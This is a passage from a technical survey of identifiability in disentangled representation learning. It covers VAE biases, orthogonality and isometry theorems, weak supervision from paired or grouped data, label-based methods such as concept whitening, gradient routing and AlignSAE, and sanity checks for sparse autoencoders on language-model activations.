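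Dropping the assumption that the factors are independent does not determine the variables either. Locatello and colleagues state the theorem only for independent factors but expect it to extend to dependent ones. If a model's latent variables may depend on each other in any way, even more combinations of variables and generator fit the same pictures.

The pictures do not determine which directions in the code should count as variables. The theorem does not concern lost information, since the rotated code still determines size and brightness exactly.

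### Why VAEs often favour particular axes

A detail of the VAE's encoder, which its designers probably chose for convenience, favours some orientations of the code over others. This makes disentanglement somewhat more likely than it would be by luck alone.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, note that the standard normal prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the code leaves log p(*x*) unchanged. The VAE objective would also stay unchanged if the encoder could rotate its noise along with its means. But the usual encoder draws independent noise for each variable. If the size variable has little noise and the brightness variable has a lot, a 45-degree rotation gives two new variables with correlated noise, which the usual encoder cannot produce.

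They show the effect with a decoder that turns a code (*x*, *y*) into three pixel values, 4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y* and 5*x* − *y*. Noise with variances σ_x² and σ_y² adds an expected squared error of

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$$

The KL term penalizes reducing the noise, and for a fixed penalty the product σ_x σ_y is roughly constant. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150, or about 24.5, reached by putting less noise on *x* than on *y*. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the weights 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to about 52.4. Training therefore favours the original code, where one variable affects the error much more than the other and can be encoded more precisely.

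The minimum in this example is about 23.2, with the axes turned roughly 5 degrees from *x* and *y*. At that angle, the pixel changes that the two latent variables cause are exactly perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified form of the objective. At its minimum, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent variable) are perpendicular at every data point. Principal component analysis selects its axes in much the same way, so a VAE performs something like a local version of it.

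A direct test is to let the encoder's noise be correlated and see whether disentanglement falls. Rolínek and colleagues did this with a β-VAE. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) applied the same idea with a more flexible noise distribution.

| Study | Data | Score | Separate noise | Noise free to correlate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | Synthetic, linear | Adapted MIG | 0.99 | 0.71 |
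| Rolínek and colleagues | dSprites | Adapted MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Simon and colleagues | 3DShapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The scores fell every time, although the pull towards independent variables was still there. Simon and colleagues add that normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn data into simple noise, have the same pull but usually do not separate factors. So independence probably did not make the VAEs work, or at least not by itself.

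The bias is still weak. Scores of 0.33 and 0.19 on simple white shapes are low, and on 3DShapes the standard deviation across ten seeds was 0.30. The mechanism also depends on the factors having unequal effects on the picture. Moving a disc sideways changes the picture exactly as much as moving it up or down by the same distance, so the mechanism does not favour horizontal and vertical position over the two diagonals.

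### Assumptions strong enough to fix the variables

Some researchers have deliberately built in stronger biases. The method in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) gives each latent variable its own short list of permitted values and moves each encoder output to the nearest one, so the decoder receives only points on a grid. A rotation by 45 degrees would place most of these points between the permitted values. But a grid also allows rearrangements that a continuous code does not. Two variables with ten values each give 100 points, and if all are equally likely, shuffling them in any way leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. The restriction can therefore help only if networks learn orderly assignments more easily than scrambled ones.

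Other work obtains proofs by restricting the generator. Horan and colleagues assume local isometry: a small step in the factors moves the picture by the same distance, whatever the starting point and direction. Equivalently, the generator's Jacobian *J* satisfies JᵀJ = I. They also assume that the factors are sufficiently non-normal. Their method applies principal component analysis to each picture and its nearest neighbours, then fits these local maps together into one set of coordinates. Given unlimited data, these coordinates are a linear mixture of the true factors, which linear ICA then separates. The proof also covers factors that satisfy the isometry condition only after each one is rescaled separately.

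They tested this on pictures from StyleGAN2, an image generator, choosing two directions in its internal space for each of eight data sets. On the set of cats, which varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they tried. The method also succeeded on the other seven sets. The pictures are realistic, but each set had only two factors, and the researchers sampled both uniformly, which guaranteed that neither was normally distributed.

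Isometry is a demanding condition that fails even for the disc pictures once size varies, because moving a large disc by one pixel changes more of the picture than moving a small one. Rescaling position cannot fix this, because the correction would depend on size. Horan and colleagues note that any smooth family of pictures has some approximately isometric description, but its variables may not be the factors anyone is looking for.

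Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, look instead at which parts of the picture each factor affects. Their strictest condition requires that different factors act on separate sets of pixels and that no factor can be split into smaller parts that do the same. A learned generator that meets this condition too recovers the factors, whatever their distribution. This suits a scene of several non-overlapping objects, where each factor is a block of variables describing one object, though the variables within a block may still be mixed. A looser condition lets the sets of pixels overlap as long as neither contains the other, which allows for some shadows and reflections. The size and brightness of a single disc fail even this condition, because changing the brightness alters the whole disc, including the edge pixels that changing the size alters.

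The strongest recent result is probably that of Simon and colleagues. They replace isometry with the property that VAEs favour by accident, namely that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions:

$$\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The changes may now differ in strength. The factors may also be statistically dependent, as long as every combination of their values can occur. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable under these assumptions if the generator is smooth and invertible and a technical condition excludes effects visible only when several factors change together.

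The example of a ball on a field shows why the condition about combinations is needed. One can describe the ball's position by its distances along two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition. On a rectangular field every pair of side distances can occur, which favours that description. On a round field it fails the condition about combinations, because a ball at the far right cannot also be at the far end. The choice of description therefore depends on the shape of the field as well as on how a person thinks about position.

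In their main experiment, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular changes fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. They did so about equally well whether or not the factors were independent. The data were generated to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often real pictures meet those assumptions. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing perpendicularity efficiently for large inputs remains an open problem.

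They describe the result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which covers unrestricted generators, but it weakens the pessimistic reading that only labels can help. However, the concepts people care about may not satisfy the result's assumptions. Size and brightness, for example, do not quite satisfy them in pictures of discs with smooth edges. Enlarging a disc brightens the pixels at its edge, and turning up its brightness brightens those same pixels along with the rest, so the two changes overlap and their product is not zero. Even when unlabelled pictures show that some set of perpendicular variables fits them, they cannot show that people's words refer to those variables.

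### Recovered variables have no names

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems of Horan and colleagues and of Simon and colleagues recover the factors only up to order and scale. For a continuous factor, an invertible change of scale must always rise or always fall, so it either preserves the ranking of the values or reverses it. A variable that should be called "size" might therefore be largest for the smallest disc.

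The disc pictures have four factors, so there are 24 ways to match names to variables. Each variable may also run in either direction, which makes 384 possibilities, and all of them fit the unlabelled pictures equally well. If each variable already tracks a single factor, choosing among them takes only a few labelled examples, that is, discs whose position, size and brightness are known.

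## Weak supervision from pairs, groups and interventions

Weak supervision can sometimes guarantee that each variable tracks a single factor, which unlabelled pictures alone cannot do. The supervision is usually the knowledge that two observations share some factors.

Suppose two pictures show discs that differ only in size. The first disc is one unit above average size, and the second is average. A code with separate variables for size and brightness puts them at (1, 0) and (0, 0), so only one variable differs. Rotating the code by 45 degrees puts them at (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), so both variables differ. Each picture on its own fits both codes equally well. But if the learner knows that the two pictures differ in only one factor, it can rule out the rotated code.

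### A theorem for pairs

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn this idea into a theorem. In their model, nature draws *d* factors and generates a picture from them. It then keeps a random subset *S* of the factors, redraws the other *k*, and generates a second picture. The learner sees both pictures but does not know which factors changed. The theorem assumes that

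- the factors are continuous and independent, and redrawn factors have the same distribution as the originals;
- the generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- *k* is known and the same for every pair;
- for every factor *i*, two randomly drawn subsets may have only that factor in common, P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0;
- the learner has unlimited pairs.

Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the joint distribution of the pairs has one latent variable for each true factor. Only the order of the variables and an invertible change of scale for each remain undetermined.

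The proof works by elimination. In pairs that share size and brightness, two of the model's variables must stay constant while the disc moves, so they can depend only on size and brightness. In pairs that share size and horizontal position, two variables must again stay constant. A variable that stays constant in both kinds of pair can depend only on size.

The condition on subsets requires enough factors to change in each pair. Two subsets of *d* − *k* factors have at least *d* − 2*k* in common, so they can overlap in a single factor only if *k* is at least (*d* − 1)/2. For the disc's four factors, at least two must change per pair. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover pairs with one change, which seem the most informative. The idea probably still works for these pairs, because comparing three subsets instead of two would isolate size.

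### The Ada-GVAE algorithm

In practice *k* is rarely known and may vary from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues therefore propose the Ada-GVAE, a β-VAE that estimates which variables each pair shares. Each training step works as follows.

1. Encode both pictures, and for each latent variable compute the divergence between its two distributions, $\delta_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_i|x_1)\,\|\,q(z_i|x_2))$.
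2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, $\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$.
3. Treat every variable below the threshold as shared. Average its two means and its two variances, and use the result for both pictures. Leave the other variables alone.
4. Decode both pictures from these codes and update the network with the β-VAE objective.

Suppose the divergences for five variables are 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.1 and 0.3. The threshold is (4.0 + 0.1)/2 = 2.05, so the algorithm marks the third variable as changed and averages each of the other four across the two pictures. If the first variable had means of 0.50 and 0.54, both become 0.52. The decoder must reconstruct two different pictures from codes that differ only in the third variable, so training pushes that variable to encode whatever distinguishes the pictures.

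The threshold can miss small changes. If the fifth divergence were 1.5 because the brightness had changed slightly, the algorithm would still average that variable and erase the change. Locatello and colleagues say that the rule always finds the right number of changes once the encoder is disentangled. That seems too strong for pairs in which one factor changes much more than another.

They tested the method on five data sets, including MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. The study covered 6,000 weakly supervised models and 9,000 unsupervised ones. They made the pairs by resampling known factors. The table gives median scores when the number of resampled factors varied from pair to pair. For each score, the unsupervised column shows the highest median among six methods.

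| Data set | DCI disentanglement, best unsupervised | DCI disentanglement, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gain is large on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, but very small on SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys. On the robot pictures, the method improves only one of the two scores. So pairs help, but outside the cleanest data they did not produce codes that reliably tie each variable to one factor.

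Pairs also make it easier to choose among trained models. When models were trained without supervision, researchers found no quantity they could compute without labels that identified the good runs. When Locatello and colleagues trained models on pairs, the reconstruction loss on those pairs was consistently related to the disentanglement scores, so they could use it to select models without labels.

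The method worked best when only one factor changed per pair, and came close to an ordinary β-VAE when nearly all factors changed. Telling the algorithm which factor had changed generally helped if that was the only change. But naming only one factor when several had changed made the results worse, because the GVAE, the older method used for this comparison, then averages variables that should differ.

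### Consistency and restrictiveness

When a person knows which factor two pictures share, that knowledge names a variable as well as separating it from the others. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines what such knowledge can guarantee, and divides disentanglement into two properties. A generator's size variable is *consistent* with size if fixing the variable fixes the disc's size, whatever values the other variables take. It is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes nothing except size. The variable disentangles size if it has both properties.

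For an encoder *e*, the same definitions run from the world to the code. Consistency means that the size variable stays the same between pictures with the same size:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|e_{\text{size}}(x) - e_{\text{size}}(x')\right\|^2 = 0 \quad \text{for pairs } (x, x') \text{ of equal size}$$

Restrictiveness means that a change in the disc's size leaves all the other variables unchanged.

| Supervision | What the learner is given | Guarantee for the size variable |
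|---|---|---|
| Restricted labels | Pictures with their sizes | Consistency |
| Matched pairs | Pairs known to have the same size | Consistency |
| Ranked pairs | Pairs, and which disc is larger | Consistency |
| Change pairs | Pairs known to differ only in size | Restrictiveness |

These guarantees require that the learned model match the joint distribution of the pictures and the supervision, and that every factor can be recovered from the picture. The factors need not be independent. Ranked pairs also fix the variable's direction, so a variable for disc size cannot be largest for the smallest disc.

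Exact size labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that also works for discs. Suppose the discs are spread evenly over a round area. A generator could draw each disc at the size given by its size variable, but also rotate its position around the centre of the area by an angle that depends on that variable. Rotating the positions this way leaves them evenly spread at every size, so the pictures and labels still have the right distribution. But raising the size variable both enlarges the disc and moves it around the centre.

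An encoder that inverts this generator still gives the correct size to someone who only reads the size variable. But a concept intervention that raises the size variable gives the later layers the code of a larger disc in a different place. Consistency therefore matters more for reading a named variable, and restrictiveness for setting one.

Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining guarantees. Consistency for one group of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for the remaining factors, and consistency for every single factor gives full disentanglement. A guarantee that holds for two groups also holds for the factors they share. For example, if the pairs in one collection differ only in size and brightness, and those in another differ only in size and horizontal position, training on both gives restrictiveness for size.

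To test the rules, Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Five of their six tests of the overlap rule gave the predicted result, and they traced the exception to a training setting. Across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though each model's supervision guaranteed only one of these properties for one factor. The other property must have come from the networks' inductive bias. They think this correlation has led many researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

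Matched pairs can also be used to test a trained encoder. Shu and colleagues compute a consistency score by dividing a variable's average squared difference within matched pairs by its average squared difference within random pairs, then subtracting the result from 1. If the squared difference in the size variable averages 0.02 for pairs of discs of equal size and 0.50 for random pairs, the score is 0.96. This test requires finding pairs of discs of equal size, but not measuring them.

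### Comparing conditions

Data often come in groups recorded under different conditions, without individual observations being paired. The iVAE, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses an observed auxiliary variable *u*, such as the time of day or the place of recording. It assumes that the factors are independent given *u*, p(*z*|*u*) = ∏ p(z_i|*u*), and that their distributions vary enough with *u*.

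In the two-factor example, suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in the morning, but size has variance 4 in the afternoon. The rotated variables are independent in the morning. In the afternoon, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6 and the rotated code violates the assumption. For *n* normally distributed factors, the general proof requires 2*n* + 1 sufficiently different conditions and shows that the factors can be recovered up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

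If only the averages differ between conditions, the rotated variables stay independent and the method may recover only an unknown linear mixture of the factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows why this is not enough for controlling a language model with steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's internal activity to change one concept. If the concepts are known only up to a linear mixture, each learned vector may change all of them. Recovering the concepts up to order and scale gives a separate vector for each one.

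Interventions, which deliberately create new conditions, are especially useful when factors influence one another, as temperature influences the colour of hot metal. Painting the metal changes the distribution of colours but not of temperatures. If a code has separate variables for the two, only one variable will change, while in a mixed code both generally will. In 2023, Buchholz and colleagues proved that a learner can identify the factors, up to order and scale, from one data set per factor in which that factor was intervened on, even without knowing which intervention affected which factor. Their proof assumes normally distributed factors that influence each other linearly, and a nonlinear generator.

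Recovering every factor this way takes a great many data sets. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, give the example of a process with 1,000 latent dimensions, for which such methods need about 1,000 data sets. They recover only the concepts someone cares about. A simple concept in their theory is a direction *a* in the latent space, and its value for an observation with latent variables *z* is the product ⟨*a*, *z*⟩. The data consist of an unfiltered collection and several collections filtered by concept, such as pictures of dark red objects. Filtering is noisy, so the collection for value *b* has the distribution

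$$p_b(z) \propto p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b - \langle a, z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in the concept's value, so a classifier whose last layer has the same quadratic form must compute the concept values to distinguish filtered from unfiltered data. Rajendran and colleagues prove that *n* concepts can be identified from *n* + 2 data sets, up to order, scale and a constant shift, so five concepts would need seven data sets instead of a thousand.

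The proof assumes that the concepts' directions are linearly independent and that the generator is differentiable and never maps two different codes to the same observation. The filtered collections must also be varied enough. In particular, for any two concepts, some collection must filter by the first and not the second. The learner does not have to know which concepts each collection was filtered by, but without that knowledge the recovered variables have no names.

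In synthetic tests with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, the recovered variables had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using true and false answers to the same questions. Steering the model raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the best earlier method they tried. Their steering also changed the model's other predictions more than that method did. They assumed that the model already represents truth as a direction, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

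The assumption that concepts are directions may be wrong. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) avoids it by comparing labelled classes, such as kinds of animal. For example, if sharks have the concepts "predator" and "ocean", and sea turtles have "shell" and "ocean", comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "shell" from each other and from "ocean". If sharks had two concepts that turtles lack, the comparison would separate those two from the rest, but not from each other.

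Recovering every concept that varies with class takes more classes. For each concept, there must be a class that has it and a group of other classes that all lack it but have no other missing concept in common. For "ocean", the class could be sharks and the group could be lions and land tortoises, which both lack "ocean" but between them have the other concepts, "predator" and "shell". Under this condition, Zheng and colleagues recover each concept that varies with class, up to order and an invertible change of scale. Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, remain together in one block.

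The theorem also requires a smooth, invertible generator and a learned model that links classes to concepts no more densely than the true process does. The least plausible assumption is that concepts are independent once the class is known. Zheng and colleagues give the example of wings and feathers, which they take to be independent among birds. Knowing that an animal is a bird may settle whether it has them, but their sizes are probably still related, since larger birds tend to have larger wings and longer feathers.

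### Sparse changes inside a language model

A language model's own answers can also define the groups. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort inputs into classes by how the model responds, then look for the concepts that explain the differences. Their main assumption is that, for each concept, there is some pair of classes where only that concept has to change to move an input from one class to the other. They also assume that the log-odds of the classes are linear in the concepts.

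One part of the training objective trains a small layer on top of the model's final activations to predict the response class. By itself, this recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a shift. A contrastive part estimates a change in a single variable for each pair of classes and searches for examples from the two classes whose codes differ by only that change. Under the assumptions, this recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

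Goyal and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with gender and income level as the true concepts. In simulated responses to a question about high earnings, the answer was usually yes for high earners and no for low earners, but depended on gender for middle earners, so the two groups of middle earners differed only in gender. DCI disentanglement was 0.91 for DistilBERT, 0.80 for Qwen-7B and 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B. A baseline trained to predict the class without the contrastive part scored 0.18, 0.06 and 0.05.

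They also examined sparse autoencoders trained on Llama's activity. The two features that best predicted the response scored at most 0.49. Even the best feature for each true concept, chosen using the labels, scored at most 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the autoencoders weren't trained to predict these responses and the simulated responses met the new method's assumptions by design.

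In a case study, Goyal and colleagues grouped prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them. The method produced two variables, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They had no true values to compare these with, and they chose the names after looking at plots of the prompts.

### Where the pairs come from

Most of the evidence comes from pairs and groups that researchers built from known factors. Outside simulations, matched pairs are easiest to get when a similarity is easier to see than to describe. Shu and colleagues suggest photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, so that nobody has to define styles of glasses. People can also often tell which of two objects is larger without measuring either. In both cases, a person or a controlled recording must still establish the similarity or the order.

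Pairs are easier to get from video, since neighbouring frames usually have much in common. Locatello and colleagues use a filmed robot arm as their motivating example, in which some joints move between two frames and others do not. But they did not train on pairs taken from video, and such pairs would break the theorem's assumptions. A joint moves a little from its last position, whereas the theorem requires a changed factor to take a new, independent value. Several joints may also move together every time, and noise or a change in the light may affect every frame.

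Text has no neighbouring frames, as video does, but people can write two versions of it, such as the true and false answers in Rajendran and colleagues' experiment. Two such answers may also differ in length or tone. Averaging over many pairs removes these other differences only if they vary in direction. If true answers are usually longer, the average will include the difference in length.

The same change can be sparse in one set of variables and not in another. Zooming a camera changes a disc's size and, unless the disc is at the centre of the image, its position. If most pairs come from zooming, a method that looks for sparse changes may learn a single "zoom" variable, which explains the pairs well but is neither size nor position. Training on pairs therefore favours learning human concepts only if the world, or the person who collects the pairs, changes those concepts separately.

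When the concepts vary separately but the pairs have no names attached, the learned variables still have to be matched to concept names. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) offers two estimators for this step. They take variables recovered by causal representation learning and use a small number of labels to find which variable belongs to which concept and how their scales are related.

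## Labelling part of the data and assigning concepts to chosen variables

If people have labelled even a small share of the data, the designer can decide before training which variable will represent a concept such as size, and train that variable to match the labels. Nobody then has to match names to variables afterwards.

### Adding a label loss to the VAE

Suppose a hundred of the disc pictures come with their true position, size and brightness. Let y_i be the value of factor *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training then maximises

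$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(x)\right] - \beta\,U - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[C(x,y)\right]$$

$$C(x,y) = -\sum_{i}\Big[y_i\log s(\mu_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-s(\mu_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the VAE objective, *U* is an optional unsupervised penalty such as the total correlation, and *C* is the label loss, averaged over the labelled pictures only. The function s(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)) maps the encoder's mean μ to a value between 0 and 1. For a disc with a size label of 0.8, the size variable's part of *C* is smallest when s(μ) = 0.8, so μ is about 1.39. If the code has more variables than there are labelled factors, the label loss does not apply to the extra variables.

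The weight γ sets how much the labels count relative to the other terms in the loss. The KL term pulls every mean towards 0, while a label of 1 pulls the mean upwards without limit. For the largest disc, ignoring reconstruction and any extra penalty, the two pulls balance at a mean of 0.40 when γ is 1 and 1.97 when γ is 16. A small γ therefore gives the size variable a narrow range and does little to stop it mixing with other factors. A very large γ risks overfitting, because an encoder can fit a hundred labels by memorising a hundred pictures.

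The idea goes back to 2014, when Kingma and colleagues trained a semi-supervised VAE with a separate variable for the picture's class, using class labels for only some of the data. Later versions extended this to other labelled variables. These methods separate the labelled factors from the rest, but the unlabelled factors stay mixed together.

### A hundred labelled pictures

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues applied the combined objective to every factor at once. They trained over 52,000 models on four sets of synthetic or staged pictures, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. A hundred examples is 0.5 per cent of the smallest set and about 0.01 per cent of the largest, dSprites.

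Labels can help even when they aren't used in training. Locatello and colleagues trained 36 versions of each of four unsupervised methods, then used the labelled pictures only to pick the best version. On dSprites, the MIG and DCI disentanglement scores computed on 100 examples ranked the models in much the same order as most of the scores computed on 10,000. A third score, SAP, was much less reliable with 100 examples, because computing it requires training a classifier for each factor, and one factor in the pictures of cars has 183 values.

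The alternative is to include the labels in the training objective. Locatello and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the labelled examples and kept 10 per cent for choosing among the trained models. With 100 labelled examples, this approach beat selecting among unsupervised models in 70.5 per cent of comparisons on a randomly drawn score and data set. The margin depends on how the unsupervised models are selected. When they used the MIG to select those models, training with labels won between 54 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the method, and about 75 per cent with 1,000 examples. So with only 100 labelled examples, selecting unsupervised models with a good score gives much of the benefit of training with labels. Unlabelled pictures also helped, as an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than both approaches on SmallNORB.

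Training with labels also fixes which variable represents size and whether its value rises or falls as size increases. This is an advantage for someone who wants named variables, but these scores don't measure it.

The labels could be surprisingly crude. With 100 examples, training with labels still beat selection in

- 64.8 per cent of comparisons when each factor had at most five coarse values;
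- 67.5 per cent when each label had a 10 per cent chance of being random;
- 50.0 per cent when the labels covered only two factors (62.6 per cent with 1,000 examples).

Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer exactly. However, the labelling errors in their test were random. A labeller who consistently called bright discs large would teach the network a variable other than size.

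The order of the label values matters more than their precision. When the researchers scrambled the order of each factor's values, the β-VAE trained with 100 labels won 33.9 per cent of comparisons against models selected by the MIG, down from 53.9 per cent. The scores don't depend on order, so the drop must come from the training. A target that jumps between neighbouring sizes is probably hard for the encoder to learn.

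The label loss requires the size variable to follow size, but *C* does not prevent a second variable from following it too. In practice, raising γ brought the table of information between factors and variables closer to one variable per factor, which raising the unsupervised penalties had not done. The labels in that data covered every factor, but in a large network they cover very few.

### Concept whitening

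A layer of an ordinary classifier may have hundreds of variables, and the designer may want to name only a handful. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, reserve axes for the chosen concepts by replacing one of the network's normalisation layers. The replacement first whitens the layer's activity *z*:

$$\psi(z) = W(z - m), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

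where *m* is the average activity and Σ its covariance matrix. Afterwards every direction has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Both properties survive any rotation. That freedom is what leaves the variables undetermined when there are no labels, and here a set of example pictures for each concept settles it. If $\bar z_j$ is the average whitened activity over the examples of concept *j*, the method looks for perpendicular unit axes q_j that maximise

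$$\sum_{j} q_j^\top \bar z_j$$

With a single concept, the best axis points toward the average of its examples. If the averages of two concepts are 60 degrees apart, the axes still have to be perpendicular, so each axis is 15 degrees away from its concept's average.

Training updates the network's weights on the main task while the axes stay fixed, and after every 20 batches it takes one step that turns the axes while the weights stay fixed. The concept examples can come from a different data set, so the main one doesn't need concept labels.

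In the main experiment, the networks classified scenes from Places365, and the concepts were objects from another dataset, such as aeroplanes, beds and people. The networks were already trained and needed only one further pass over the data. Accuracy on four architectures changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. The change was this small partly because whitening and rotation only change the layer's coordinates and discard no information.

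Chen and colleagues also measured how well the layer separates seven concepts, by dividing the average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts by the average between examples of the same concept. The ratio fell from 0.94 in the standard network to 0.35. But rotation does not change angles, so this figure reflects the whitening and would be the same whichever way the axes pointed. The pictures that activate each axis most are better evidence for the names. At the sixteenth layer, these pictures showed the right objects. At the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey things on a blue background, and a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. The method gives "airplane" an axis whether or not the layer can recognise aeroplanes, and it does not penalise traces of aeroplanes on the many unnamed axes.

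### Gradient routing

Another way to reserve a place is to control which parts of the network learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) gives each training example its own mask over the network's connections. The mask multiplies the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. In the usual case its entries are 1 or 0, and a layer's activity *a* becomes

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

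where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. The output is therefore unchanged for any mask, and only the learning differs. To reserve ten units for medical text, one would let gradients from medical documents through those ten units alone.

This method needs only a rough sorting of the data, with no numerical target for any unit, but it guarantees less than a label loss does. Units outside the reserved region can still respond to medical text using what they learned from other text, and later layers can learn to use their outputs. The mask also does not determine what each of the ten units will represent. One therefore has to test whether the named region holds what its name suggests, for instance by switching it off.

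### Sparse autoencoders with reserved features

People usually name a sparse autoencoder's features after training. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead reserved some features for named concepts and trained them with labels. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were the kinds of fact a question could be about: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The autoencoder had one reserved feature, or slot, for each concept and 10,000 free features.

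The training has two stages. The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct GPT-2's activity without labels. The second stage keeps the reconstruction and sparsity terms and adds three more:

- a label loss, which makes the slot for the right concept the most active of the six;
- a decorrelation penalty on covariance between slots and free features;
- an answer loss, which requires the active slot to help predict the first token of the answer.

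GPT-2's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the right slot was the most active when questions were phrased in ways absent from training. They also tested whether they could change GPT-2's answer by adding a multiple of another slot's direction to its activity at layer 6. A swap succeeded if, for example, GPT-2 gave a person's university when asked for their birth date. The table gives the results with each added term removed in turn, at the strength that worked best for each version.

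| Version | Right slot, new phrasings | Successful swaps | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No label loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation penalty | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No answer loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

(The paper's abstract gives 94.8 per cent for swaps, but its results give 85 per cent.) Without the decorrelation penalty, a person could still read the concept from the slots most of the time but could hardly change the answer through them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concept information leaking into the free features. The last row is harder to explain, because the slots identify the concept no better than chance, yet most swaps work at fifty times the usual strength.

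Control in the full version was also sensitive to strength. Success fell from 85 per cent at strength 2 to 23 per cent at strength 10, though most failed swaps still gave the right kind of answer, such as a university but the wrong one.

### What labels add to a sparse autoencoder

Yang and colleagues compare AlignSAE with an autoencoder of the same design trained without labels. The unlabelled version spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features, while AlignSAE used about one. This comparison favours AlignSAE, because the measure as they define it covers only AlignSAE's reserved slots and so cannot exceed six. The MIG was 0.173 with labels and 0.000 without. Even 0.173 is low on a scale that runs to 1, perhaps because the label loss only requires the right slot to be the most active, so other slots can respond too.

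There are stronger reasons to doubt features learned without supervision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent.

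One study compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. It used real activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features.

| Test | Trained | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
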